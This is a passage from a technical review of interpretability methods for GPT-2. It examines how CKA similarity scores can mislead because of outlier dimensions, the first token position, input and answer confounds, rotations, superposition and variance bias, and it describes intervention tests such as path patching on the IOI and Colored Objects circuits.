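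Later work suggests that these dimensions do matter. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some values in GPT-2's penultimate layer reach 3,000, and argues that models use massive activations to add constant terms to the attention computation. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), setting even the largest few to zero makes a model collapse. This needn't contradict the 2021 result, which concerned the last layers. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) offers a possible explanation, which is that large activations at the first position matter for predictions at other tokens but not at the current one. A dimension can therefore be essential to the model and still carry almost no information about how two prompts differ.

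The first token position can make unrelated tasks look similar. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that in GPT-2 small, the residual stream vector at this position is more than 10 times as long as at other positions, except in the early layers and the final one. The vector is also nearly the same for every text: in layers 2 to 11, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between any two tokens at that position. Suppose a researcher uses every token as a row, with 20 tokens per prompt. One row in 20 is then a nearly constant vector of 10 times the usual length, in the same places in both matrices. If everything else has an effective dimension of 25, two unrelated tasks would score about 0.998. The curve would be high through the middle layers and drop sharply at the end, where the first position is no longer unusual.

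Leaving out the first position prevents this. Averaging over tokens works only if all the prompts have the same length, because the average divides the first position's constant vector by the number of tokens, so the vector's contribution varies with prompt length. A curve computed only at the final token avoids the first position, though other high-variance dimensions may still affect it. To find out, one can compute the share of variance in the top five dimensions at each layer.

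If that share is large, two simple corrections are to standardize each dimension, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, or to remove the top principal components. Timkey and van Schijndel had the most success with standardization, which brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word meaning in nearly every layer of every model. Removing the top seven principal components failed in GPT-2's last layer. However, standardization gives a dimension with almost no variation as much weight as any other.

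The other correction is to delete the dimensions that dominate the similarity score. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Perturbations Propagate*, a study of how corrupted text affects GPT-2. They ranked the dimensions by their variance on clean text, removed the top five from both the clean and corrupted activation matrices, and then computed CKA between the two at each layer. When comparing two tasks, it seems better to remove the top few dimensions for each task from both matrices, since different dimensions may dominate in each.

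### Changing the scores on purpose

Davari and colleagues also showed that a network's CKA scores can change greatly with little effect on its accuracy. They took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its original outputs while making the table of CKA scores between its layers match a target. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made every layer similar to every other, 85.4% when they made every layer dissimilar, and still above 85% when they made the table look like a Christmas tree or a goblin.

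Davari and colleagues examined one of these networks and found that training had raised the scores by moving the representations of some images from a single class far away from the rest of the data. The training objective did not explicitly require this change, which is the kind their theorem describes.

This is good evidence that a network's outputs don't determine its CKA scores, but weaker evidence about GPT-2, because nobody trained GPT-2 to produce a particular similarity curve. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, since many applications may never involve the changes they studied. They recommend using several similarity measures together. A later result on language models also suggests that a change in CKA need not mean a change in what a network learns. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*,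 used CKA to try to make the members of an ensemble learn different things. This helped with image classifiers, but none of the versions Yunis tried on language models did better than an ensemble of ordinary models with different random seeds.

### Prompts that look alike

Two prompts with nearly the same words will have similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, trained or not. If prompts 1 and 2 are alike in both tasks, and prompts 1 and 3 are different in both, the score will be high in the early layers. It will tend to fall as later layers transform the activations, which produces the curve described in the first reading.

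Davari and colleagues compared three copies of an image classifier: one trained normally, one trained on random labels so that it could only memorize the images, and one with random weights. The early layers had relatively high CKA across the three, although their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for classifying images. Two networks can therefore have high CKA in their early layers without either having learned anything useful, let alone the same thing.

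In 2022, Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed a correction based on regression:

1. Compute a Gram matrix $K_0$ from the inputs themselves.
2. Find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits the activations' Gram matrix $K$. The coefficient is $\alpha = \langle K, K_0\rangle/\langle K_0, K_0\rangle$, where the brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries.
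3. Subtract it, leaving $K - \alpha K_0$, and do the same for $L$.
4. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the results, rescale, and compute CKA as usual.

Without the fourth step, the correction is an ordinary partial correlation. Let $c$ be the CKA between the two tasks' activations, and let $a$ and $b$ be the CKA of each with the inputs. With centered Gram matrices, the corrected score is

$$\frac{c - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

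If both sets of activations score 0.9 against the inputs, input similarity alone would produce a raw score of 0.81 between the two sets, which the correction reduces to 0. The correction would reduce a raw score of 0.90 to 0.47.

Cui and colleagues tried the method on the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 20 images. Ordinary CKA was 0.99 between two randomized networks, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned copy. After the correction the order reversed, with 0.43 for the randomized pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. (With only 20 images, sample-size bias may account for part of these scores.)

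In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs trained on two different image collections. They measured the share of trained pairs that scored significantly higher than the random ones. Averaged over all the blocks of layers, the correction raised this share from 24% to 50%. In the third and fourth blocks, every trained pair scored significantly higher with corrected CKA, and none did with ordinary CKA. In later blocks, none did with either version, perhaps because the two collections contain different kinds of object.

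Cui and colleagues gave both networks the same inputs, so applying the correction to two GPT-2 tasks requires some decisions. The tasks have different prompts, which gives two input matrices, and it seems safest to regress both out of each task's activations. The average embedding of a prompt's tokens is a reasonable choice of input. The final token's embedding is unsuitable because it is often the same for every prompt. The method also assumes that input similarity has a linear effect, and it probably doesn't remove all of that effect, since a similarity of 0.43 remained between randomized networks. It may also remove too much if both tasks depend on which names are in the prompt, because subtracting the similarity due to names will hide some of the feature reuse that the researcher wants to find.

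A second control, which avoids the regression, is to run the same paired prompts through a GPT-2 with random weights and plot its similarity curve beside the trained model's. Any similarity in the untrained model comes from the prompts, the pairing and the architecture, because there is no learned mechanism for the tasks to share. The untrained score can be high, as it was for the randomized language models that Tang and colleagues compared. It is best to average over several sets of random weights.

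There is more than one way to randomize GPT-2:

- Drawing all the weights afresh also randomizes the embeddings, so "cup" and "mug" are no more alike than any other two words. The baseline then reflects only literal overlap between prompts.
- Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the layers preserves similarity of meaning between words. If the real curve is no higher than this one, there is no sign that the trained layers made the tasks more alike.
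- Shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix keeps the weights' overall distribution, which fresh random weights may not match. Cui and colleagues used this as an alternative way to make random networks.

Neither control appears to be routine. Brown and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of Pythia models of different sizes, and suggest that the models share a step that combines word fragments into more useful units. This is plausible, but the models were also given the same text, which would raise early similarity regardless of what the layers computed.

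### Answers that look alike

Paired prompts with the same correct answer can raise the late-layer scores, as noted earlier, and so can matching *types* of answer.

A format that is constant within each task has no direct effect on CKA, because centering removes it. But a format that varies can raise CKA if it varies in the same rows of both prompt sets. Suppose the first half of each set calls for a capitalized word and the second half for a lowercase one. If this difference accounts for 30% of the variance in the last layer for each task, and the remaining variance is unrelated between tasks and has an effective dimension of 25, CKA is about 0.82. If similarity was low in earlier layers, the curve would rise at the end, as if the tasks converged on a shared mechanism. If the early layers also scored high because the prompts look alike, the curve would dip in the middle and recover.

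Using a single answer format within each task prevents this. If that isn't possible, shuffling rows only within each format shows how much of the score comes from the format.

### Which control exposes which distortion

| Distortion | Shape it can imitate | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared content persists in the residual stream | High throughout, or high early and low late | Compare layer updates, or subtract the average for each shared name |
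| A few extreme prompts in one task | Low throughout, or a sudden drop | Remove the most extreme 1% and 10% of pairs |
| Extreme prompts in the same rows of both tasks | High throughout | The same |
| A few high-variance dimensions | High or low in the late layers | Standardize, or delete the top few dimensions |
| First position included | High in the middle, with a drop at the end | Leave out the first position |
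| Prompts alike on the surface | High early, low late | Regress out input similarity, and compare with an untrained GPT-2 |
| Answer formats that vary together | A rise at the end | Use one format, or shuffle within formats |

Most of these controls can also remove similarity that matters. For example, the first principal component may be a feature that both tasks use, and deleting it would lower the curve even though the tasks share that feature. It helps to apply every control that changes the activations to the same-task ceiling as well. If standardization lowers the score between IOI and another task from 0.80 to 0.30 but leaves the IOI ceiling at 0.90, the original 0.80 mostly reflected a few high-variance dimensions. If the ceiling also falls to 0.30, standardization has made the comparison worse at detecting similarity, and the lower score is weak evidence that the tasks differ.

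## Whether matching geometry implies matching computation

A CKA of exactly 1 between two tasks at some layer doesn't imply that the tasks share a mechanism, or even that any single component responds to both of them. This is true even if the researcher has solved every problem discussed so far, with plenty of prompts, the right pairing, and no outlier or leftover content distorting the score.

### The same geometry in different directions

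Take four pairs of prompts and a yes-or-no property $x = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. On task A, GPT-2 encodes the property along a unit vector $u$. On task B it encodes the same property along a unit vector $v$ at right angles to $u$. The activation matrices are $X = xu^\top$ and $Y = xv^\top$, and their Gram matrices are

$$K = x(u^\top u)x^\top = xx^\top, \qquad L = x(v^\top v)x^\top = xx^\top.$$

The directions cancel out, so CKA is 1. Now consider an attention head that takes the inner product of each activation with $u$. On task A the result is $Xu = x$, the property. On task B the result is $Yu = x(v^\top u) = 0$ for every prompt. Ablating this head could ruin task A without affecting task B.

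Here the same head processes both tasks with the same weights, so the direction of an activation determines whether the head responds to it at all. Two separately trained networks, by contrast, would each have learned to read their own direction.

The example is an instance of the general fact that two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix always differ by an orthogonal transformation. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) uses this fact for a different purpose. A CKA of 1 therefore means that, after centering and rescaling, task B's activations are a rotated or reflected copy of task A's. CKA gives no information about which rotation or reflection relates them.

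Comparing the tasks' covariance matrices directly would expose the difference. The numerator of that score is $\|XY^\top\|_F^2$, and here $XY^\top = x(u^\top v)x^\top = 0$. But the direct comparison ignores which prompt has which value, so it misses something that CKA detects. Let $z = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ be an unrelated property:

| Task A | Task B | CKA | Cosine between covariance matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
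| $x$ along $u$ | $x$ along $u$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x$ along $u$ | $x$ along $v$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x$ along $u$ | $z$ along $u$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x$ along $u$ | $z$ along $v$ | 0 | 0 |

Both scores can be 1 even if task B encodes $x$ along $-u$, in which case the head receives "no" wherever it would have received "yes". A researcher who knows what the property is can check for this by subtracting the average activation of the "no" prompts from that of the "yes" prompts on each task, then taking the cosine of the angle between the two difference vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

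It isn't clear how common such cases are in GPT-2. A token has the same embedding in every task, so information that comes straight from the embeddings starts out in the same direction. But each head writes to the residual stream through its own learned matrix. If different heads copy a name to the final token in tasks A and B, the name can end up in a different direction in each task. These cases therefore seem most likely at the final token in the later layers.

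### The same function with different geometry

Conversely, two networks can compute exactly the same function with dissimilar activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for two-layer linear networks, which compute $\hat y = W_2W_1x$ and have hidden activations $h = W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output the same for every input but changes the hidden activations to $Qh$. Unless $Q$ only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the activations, their Gram matrix will generally change.

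Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of weights that solve a task optimally. In most of that set, the hidden layer's similarity matrix can take almost any form. For example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the outline of an elephant without affecting the output. They also took random walks through the set and compared networks along the way using representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA is closely related to CKA and correlates the entries of two similarity matrices. The correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones.

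There is an important exception. Suppose that random noise disturbs the weights and the network has to perform as well as possible on average. Noise in $W_2$ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and noise in $W_1$ does more damage when $W_2$ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the best networks are the optimal solutions that minimize

$$\|H\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2,$$

where $H$ holds the hidden activations, one row per input. Braun and colleagues proved that all of these networks have the same Gram matrix. If the inputs are linearly independent, it reduces to $(TT^\top)^{1/2}$, where $T$ holds the correct outputs. The geometry then depends only on the task, and a comparison between two such networks does contain information about their functions. (It can still miss a difference. Reversing the sign of every correct output leaves $TT^\top$ unchanged, so a network and its exact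 opposite would score 1.)

Robustness to input noise doesn't determine the geometry, because the expected loss under that noise depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same for every choice of $Q$. Good performance on new data doesn't determine it either.

Nobody knows whether GPT-2's geometry is mostly determined by the task or nearly arbitrary. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favor small weights may push networks toward task-determined geometry, but they call this an inductive bias rather than a general principle. Their theorems also compare networks that can have different weights, whereas two tasks in GPT-2 use the same weights. So their result refutes a general rule that the same function implies the same geometry, but we can't use it to estimate how often the rule fails between two tasks in one model.

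Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found a much more restricted change that also alters the geometry. For example, four neurons might encode a position on a circle, each responding to half of it, with their preferred positions 90 degrees apart. Rotating all the preferred positions by 45 degrees doesn't affect any task that treats all positions alike, and a linear readout can still recover the position exactly. But the inner products change. For four test points 90 degrees apart, neighboring points have an inner product of 0 in one arrangement and 0.5 in the other, and CKA between the two arrangements is 0.82.

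The effect also appeared in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character and estimated how far each network's arrangement was rotated. CKA between two networks fell as the difference in angle grew (correlation −0.91), while reconstruction error had no clear relation to the angle (correlation 0.03). This could affect a comparison within GPT-2 only if two sets of components encoded the same variable, such as a year, with differently placed response ranges. That is conceivable, but there is no evidence of it yet.

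### Simple features dominate the score

A more practical worry for GPT-2 is that CKA weights features by their variance, which may have little to do with their importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to output two independent features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly on new data, and the features played the same role, each determining one output.

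In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature nonetheless explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard feature only about 5%. Both features had a causal effect on the network's answers. Adding a multiple of one feature's difference vector to the activations flipped the answers for that feature without changing those for the other, and the hard feature required a smaller change to the activations.

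Applying these numbers to CKA shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two tasks each have an easy feature with 50% of the variance and a hard feature with 5%, and that the remaining 45% is spread evenly over 50 directions. With many prompts:

- If the tasks share only the easy feature, CKA is 0.97.
- If they share only the hard feature, CKA is 0.01.
- If they share everything except the hard feature, CKA is 0.99.

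So a score of 0.99 can occur even when the feature that determines the answer doesn't match at all. IOI could plausibly be such a case. Its answer depends on which name occurs twice, which is a relation between tokens rather than a simple fact about individual tokens, such as which names are in the sentence.

The imbalance has at least two causes. Networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned early get more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, so its variance tends to be spread over several intermediate patterns.

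The bias toward simpler features isn't universal. In Transformers trained on letter sequences, simpler features and those that appeared earlier in the answer generally had more variance just before the output. But in the part of the model that processed the input, features that involved more letters were stronger. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn. The largest feature in GPT-2 may therefore not always be the simplest.

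Lampinen and colleagues also used RSA to test how this affects comparisons between networks. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. A ceiling based on separately trained models, such as two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned with different random seeds, can therefore be too low. If a hard task lets the copies arrive at different patterns, their similarity score is low, and a comparison with an easier task can exceed it.

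Changing the metric may not help much. In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance would give noise as much weight as signal. Interventions can't fully solve the problem either if researchers choose targets by looking for high-variance features, because they may never test the others. As an extreme example, Lampinen and colleagues mention homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation is perfectly systematic, but the encryption is designed to make the intermediate values unreadable. Real networks presumably don't go that far, in part because such schemes are slow, but in principle a computation doesn't have to have a recognizable geometry.

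However, the similarity in these experiments is real. A network that computes an easy and a hard feature looks like one that computes only the easy feature because the two networks share the easy feature's computation. Their similarity does not imply that they share all their computation.

### Similar activations without similar behavior

Two studies of sequence models also suggest that similar representations need not mean similar computation, though neither compares two tasks within one model. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers of different sizes and random starting points on an artificial language with nested structure, then tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar input. Although the models were trained on the same task, those with similar representations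 did not always make similar predictions on the unfamiliar inputs, and the results depended on which representations were compared.

*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* reports moderate CKA between sequence models that all performed near chance, and attributes it to shared heuristics or to structure in the data. Both are real similarities, but neither is a shared solution, because none of the models had learned to solve the task.

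One result in the same study looks more favorable to CKA. On a task with nested brackets, a normalized similarity index was 0.90 between two kinds of recurrent network (an older design that processes one token at a time) but only 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the Transformer. The recurrent networks may solve the task in a similar way and the Transformer in a different one. But the recurrent networks also performed much better overall, so the gap could instead reflect whether the models had learned the tasks.

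### Superposition can hide shared features

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. It does this by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Two networks may represent the same features but differ in which ones overlap.

For a small example, take four independent features with equal variance in a space of two dimensions. Network A puts features 1 and 2 at opposite ends of one axis, and features 3 and 4 at opposite ends of the other. Network B pairs 1 with 3, and 2 with 4. Each network can usually tell its features apart, because two features on the same axis are rarely active together. Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the tables of inner products between feature directions:

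$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&0&0\\ -1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&-1\\ 0&0&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&-1&0\\ 0&1&0&-1\\ -1&0&1&0\\ 0&-1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With many examples, CKA between the networks is the cosine of the angle between these tables. Only the diagonals match, so the score is 4/8, or 0.5, even though both networks represent the same four features. If the networks give $F$ features random directions in $N$ dimensions, CKA is about $N/(N+F)$, which is 0.09 when there are ten times as many features as dimensions.

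Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied the effect with other measures. They trained pairs of small networks, with different random starting points, to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair arranged their common features differently. Longon and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to separate the features, and compared the networks with a soft-matching score, which pairs up neurons and averages their correlations. Using the autoencoders' features instead of the raw neurons raised the score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because that pair had few features in common.

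In larger image models the results were mostly similar. The score rose at both depths Longon and colleagues tested in a vision Transformer and in a deep layer of an older type of image network, but fell in that network's middle layer. They can't verify how these models arrange their features, and they acknowledge that the autoencoders might be creating new features instead of recovering existing ones. They leave the extension to geometric measures such as RSA to future work. The size of the effect on CKA could be quite different, because CKA is unaffected by rotations, whereas soft-matching depends on which neurons represent a feature.

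The problem should be less severe between two tasks in GPT-2 than between two networks. If a feature has the same direction on both tasks, its overlaps with other features are the same too. The arrangement can differ when different components write the feature for each task. Within a single model, a researcher can also run the activations from both tasks through the same sparse autoencoder and see directly which features are active in each. However, these autoencoders are biased toward high-variance features because they learn to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible, as Lampinen and colleagues note in their 2024 paper.

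### The case that similarity does imply something

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) proved that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Braun and colleagues found that either can occur without the other, but the disagreement is mostly over what "functional" means.

Almudévar and Ortega count two representations as similar if each can be converted into the other without loss by a permitted kind of map, such as a linear one. They count them as functionally similar for a task if each can replace the other, after conversion, with no loss of performance. They prove that similar representations are also functionally similar. If a map $s$ converts representation 1 into representation 2, and a readout $r$ solves the task from representation 2, then applying $s$ and then $r$ solves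 it from representation 1. Functionally similar representations need not be similar, because both can contain what the task needs but differ in everything else.

The theorem is about what a representation could support given a suitable converter, while Braun and colleagues asked what the network outputs. The orthogonal-directions example satisfies the theorem, because rotating $v$ onto $u$ would let the head read the property on task B. But GPT-2 may contain nothing that performs this rotation, in which case the head doesn't read the property on that task. Applied to two tasks in one model, the theorem would at most show that the same information is available in both, which is necessary for feature reuse but not enough for a shared mechanism. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, since it assumes two representations of the same input, and paired prompts are different inputs.

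Almudévar and Ortega measured similarity by how much of the variance in each representation a map from the other could explain, and took the lower of the two figures. They linked this measure to CKA only by experiment. Across pairs of layers in simple image classifiers, CKA tracked it closely when the maps were limited to rotation and uniform scaling ($R^2 = 0.937$). In a larger set of 12,459 comparisons between layers of image models, the probability that one representation could replace another while keeping at least 95% of the original accuracy approached 1 as the variance-based similarity approached 1. Replacement also often preserved accuracy when this similarity was low. None of the models was a Transformer.

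Their two-way measure can also distinguish partial overlap from complete containment. A CKA of 0.71, as between $x$ and the pair $(x, z)$, could mean either. A linear map recovers $x$ perfectly from the pair, but a linear map from $x$ explains only half of the pair's variance. Reporting both figures would show when one task's activations contain everything in the other's plus something extra.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make a more ambitious connection, from representations to algorithms. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Let $d_{\text{interp}}$ be the distance between the two sets of implementations, and $d_{\text{repr}}$ the error when linear maps predict each model's activations from the other's. Under their assumptions,

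$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)+1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta.$$

If all the other terms are small, similar activations imply similar algorithms, and very different activations imply different ones. The other terms are:

- $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of a single interpretation can vary. If one algorithm has many dissimilar implementations, similar activations imply little.
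- $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ measure how far the activations at each layer are from being a linear function of the model's output, and the reverse.
- $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the two models' outputs.
- $\omega$ is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the activations.
- $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations.

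These conditions are hard for GPT-2 to meet. On IOI, the early layers at the final token don't yet contain the answer, so including them makes $\delta$ large. The theorem also concerns two models on one shared task. Even a loose analogue for two different tasks, such as IOI and greater-than, would have a large $\Delta$, because one task's answers are names and the other's are numbers. The bounds would then allow almost anything. CKA can't simply replace $d_{\text{repr}}$ either, because the matrix $Q$ that Braun and colleagues used can lower CKA a great deal, even though a linear map can undo $Q$ exactly.

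The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Sun and Toneva's method, Congruity, compares two models by making variants of each, altering components that don't affect its behavior. It then checks whether the variants of one model are closer to each other than to the other model. A score near 1 means similarity can't separate the two models, and a score near 0 means it separates them easily. Sun and Toneva tested the method on Transformers they built to detect whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10, using six known algorithms. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Scores between different algorithms averaged 0.43 among the four that begin by sorting, but only 0.01 between those and the two that count, even though all the models gave nearly the same answers.

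On IOI, the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.13 against each other on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. This agrees with earlier work that found different IOI circuits in the two families. However, a few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva couldn't establish why.

In one experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2: ordinary next-token prediction and labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on. The score across all tokens was 0.48. It was clearly higher for predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they expected to depend mostly on grammar. It was no higher for articles and prepositions. This is suggestive, but the bounds don't cover it, and they didn't independently check whether the model uses the same procedure for both tasks.

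Congruity also uses information that a CKA curve lacks. To make the variants, a researcher must first use interventions to find which components are unimportant for each task. The variants show how much the activations can change while the mechanism stays the same.

### Which inferences survive

A CKA very close to 1 between two tasks in one model is evidence that the largest differences among the prompts follow the same pattern on both tasks, and so that the same high-variance information is present in both. It is not evidence about low-variance features or about whether the model uses the information.

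Comparing directions as well strengthens the inference. If the property has the same direction and sign on both tasks, a component that reads that direction will receive the same signal. The component may still respond differently, because the tasks' average activations can differ and centering removes them from the comparison. A neuron in an MLP block could be active around one average and inactive around the other. An attention head's output also depends on the activations at other tokens. A component's output is guaranteed to match on both tasks only if everything it reads matches, including the averages.

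A low score implies that the dominant patterns differ under the chosen pairing. The tasks could still share a feature that has little variance, or one whose overlaps differ when different components write it. Even a perfectly measured low score therefore doesn't show that the tasks use separate circuits.

Reasoning from mechanism to geometry works somewhat better, provided that we compare the outputs of individual heads. If the same head does the same job on both tasks, its output should vary with the same variable in the same way. Pairing the prompts by that variable should then give a high CKA for the head's output, as long as the output contains little else. A low score would count against the head doing the same job. We can't derive a comparable prediction from the hypothesis of separate circuits, because two tasks with the same names in their prompts can have similar activations at every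 layer regardless of which components produce the answers.

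## Testing for a shared mechanism by intervention

A full test of whether two tasks share a mechanism has four steps: find the components that drive each task, ablate each set and measure both tasks, patch activations from one task into the other, and check that the answer changes as the transferred information predicts. The three hypotheses make different predictions:

| Step | Feature reuse | Shared mechanism | Separate circuits |
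|---|---|---|---|
| Find the components | In common: only those that write the shared feature | Mostly the same components, in the same order | Little in common beyond what almost any text requires |
| Ablate each set | Removing what writes the feature harms both tasks; removing later components harms one | Removing either set harms both tasks | Removing a set harms only its own task |
| Patch across tasks | Works where the model writes the feature, but not at later components | Works at every stage | Works no better than an irrelevant patch |
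| Check the answer | Follows the new value, by the second task's own procedure | Follows the new value, through the same later components | No predicted change |

Two tasks can also reuse a feature and then process it with separate circuits. In that case the feature-reuse predictions should hold, and the components after the shared feature should behave like separate circuits.

### Finding the components

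Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect on later heads. Path patching isolates a single connection, so it also shows the order in which components act. Merullo and colleagues describe it as four runs on two prompts, A and B, that differ in one word:

1. Run the model on A and store every activation.
2. Do the same on B.
3. Run the model on B again, but replace the output of one head, the sender, with its value from A. Hold the later heads at their stored values from B, except for chosen receivers, which recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
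4. Run the model on B once more with the receivers' new outputs in place, and measure the change in the logits.

The search goes backward through the model. The logits are the first receiver, and the heads that affect them most become the receivers in the next round.

Comparing the two lists of components isn't enough to show whether the tasks share a mechanism. A head on both lists may do nothing specific to either task, like the attention sink (a head that attends mostly to an uninformative token) that Li and Subramani found in all six of their circuits in one Llama model. Different lists don't prove that the circuits are separate either. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), searches on different tasks returned different heads, but interventions found on one task transferred to others.

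### Ablating each set and patching across tasks

Ablation gives four measurements, one for each combination of ablated set and task. They need a control, because removing many heads at random also impairs the model. When Lan and colleagues removed the heads that Llama-2-7B uses to continue sequences, the model failed on at least 92% of the two-digit additions and subtractions they tested. Removing 100 random heads made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. It also seems worth ablating the shared components separately from those in only one circuit, since a large shared part could hide a small but essential difference.

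If ablating a head harms performance on both tasks, both depend on it, but it may still do a different job in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that a head reused by different tasks often produces different outputs for them. Patching is a better test of what the head does, provided the researcher predicts the new answer in advance.

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, intervened within single tasks. Each of their prompts combines a context, such as a story, with a request, such as a question about the city in the story. They copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, at a middle layer, into a run on a second prompt. If the first prompt contains a request for the city, and the second contains a story about Bob in Paris with a different request, the model should now answer "Paris". They tested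 18 models, including GPT-2 small, on tasks from six domains. In 98 of 106 model-task combinations, forcing the model to separate request and context in this way preserved more than 70% of the correct answer's original probability.

This suggests that many tasks have the same division of labor, with middle layers processing the request and late layers retrieving the answer. It doesn't show that the tasks use the same components. *Weight Patching* (2026) also found a common division of labor across six instruction-following tasks, but restoring the neurons located for one task usually helped that task most.

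The greater-than task would be a good place to try the same kind of patch between tasks. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 small also uses the greater-than circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". A researcher could run an ordinary greater-than prompt with the start year 1782, then copy the outputs of the heads that carry that year into a run on this second prompt. If the tasks share a mechanism, the model should favor two-digit completions above 82 instead of above 32.

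For "1732 is smaller than 17", where the model repeats the 32 using other components, the same patch should do little. But copying the residual stream at the year itself, a few layers in, might change the answer from 32 to 82. That would be evidence of feature reuse with separate circuits. (At the very first layer, the swap amounts to retyping the year, so success there would mean nothing.)

A patch from another task can also disrupt a run just because the activation is unfamiliar. Copying an activation from a greater-than prompt with the same year, 1732, measures this disruption, since the answer shouldn't change. Copying from a prompt of the second task with the year 1782 shows how large the effect could be.

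### IOI and Colored Objects: shared ends, different middle

The most detailed comparison of two tasks in GPT-2 is Merullo and colleagues' study of IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium. They applied path patching to both tasks and found three stages in each:

| Stage | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name | Largely the same heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list |
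| Direct the mover heads | Three inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name | Three content-gatherer heads tell them which object the question is about |
| Produce the answer | Mover heads copy the other name, and a negative mover head lowers the logit of the repeated one | Mostly the same mover heads copy a color, and the negative mover head does very little |

Keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage gave 32 distinct heads across the two circuits, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover were only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of 29 and 28 heads, the sizes of these circuits, would share about two.

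Merullo and colleagues tested what the content gatherer heads do by blocking their attention from the last token to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among the three colors would give. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects, but they aren't useful. They spread their attention over all three colors and the answer to the worked example, so they don't single out the wrong options. Replacing their outputs during path patching improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover head mostly attends to the first token of the prompt.

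To supply the missing step, Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to attend from the last token to the two wrong colors, with half of the attention on each. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the three inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

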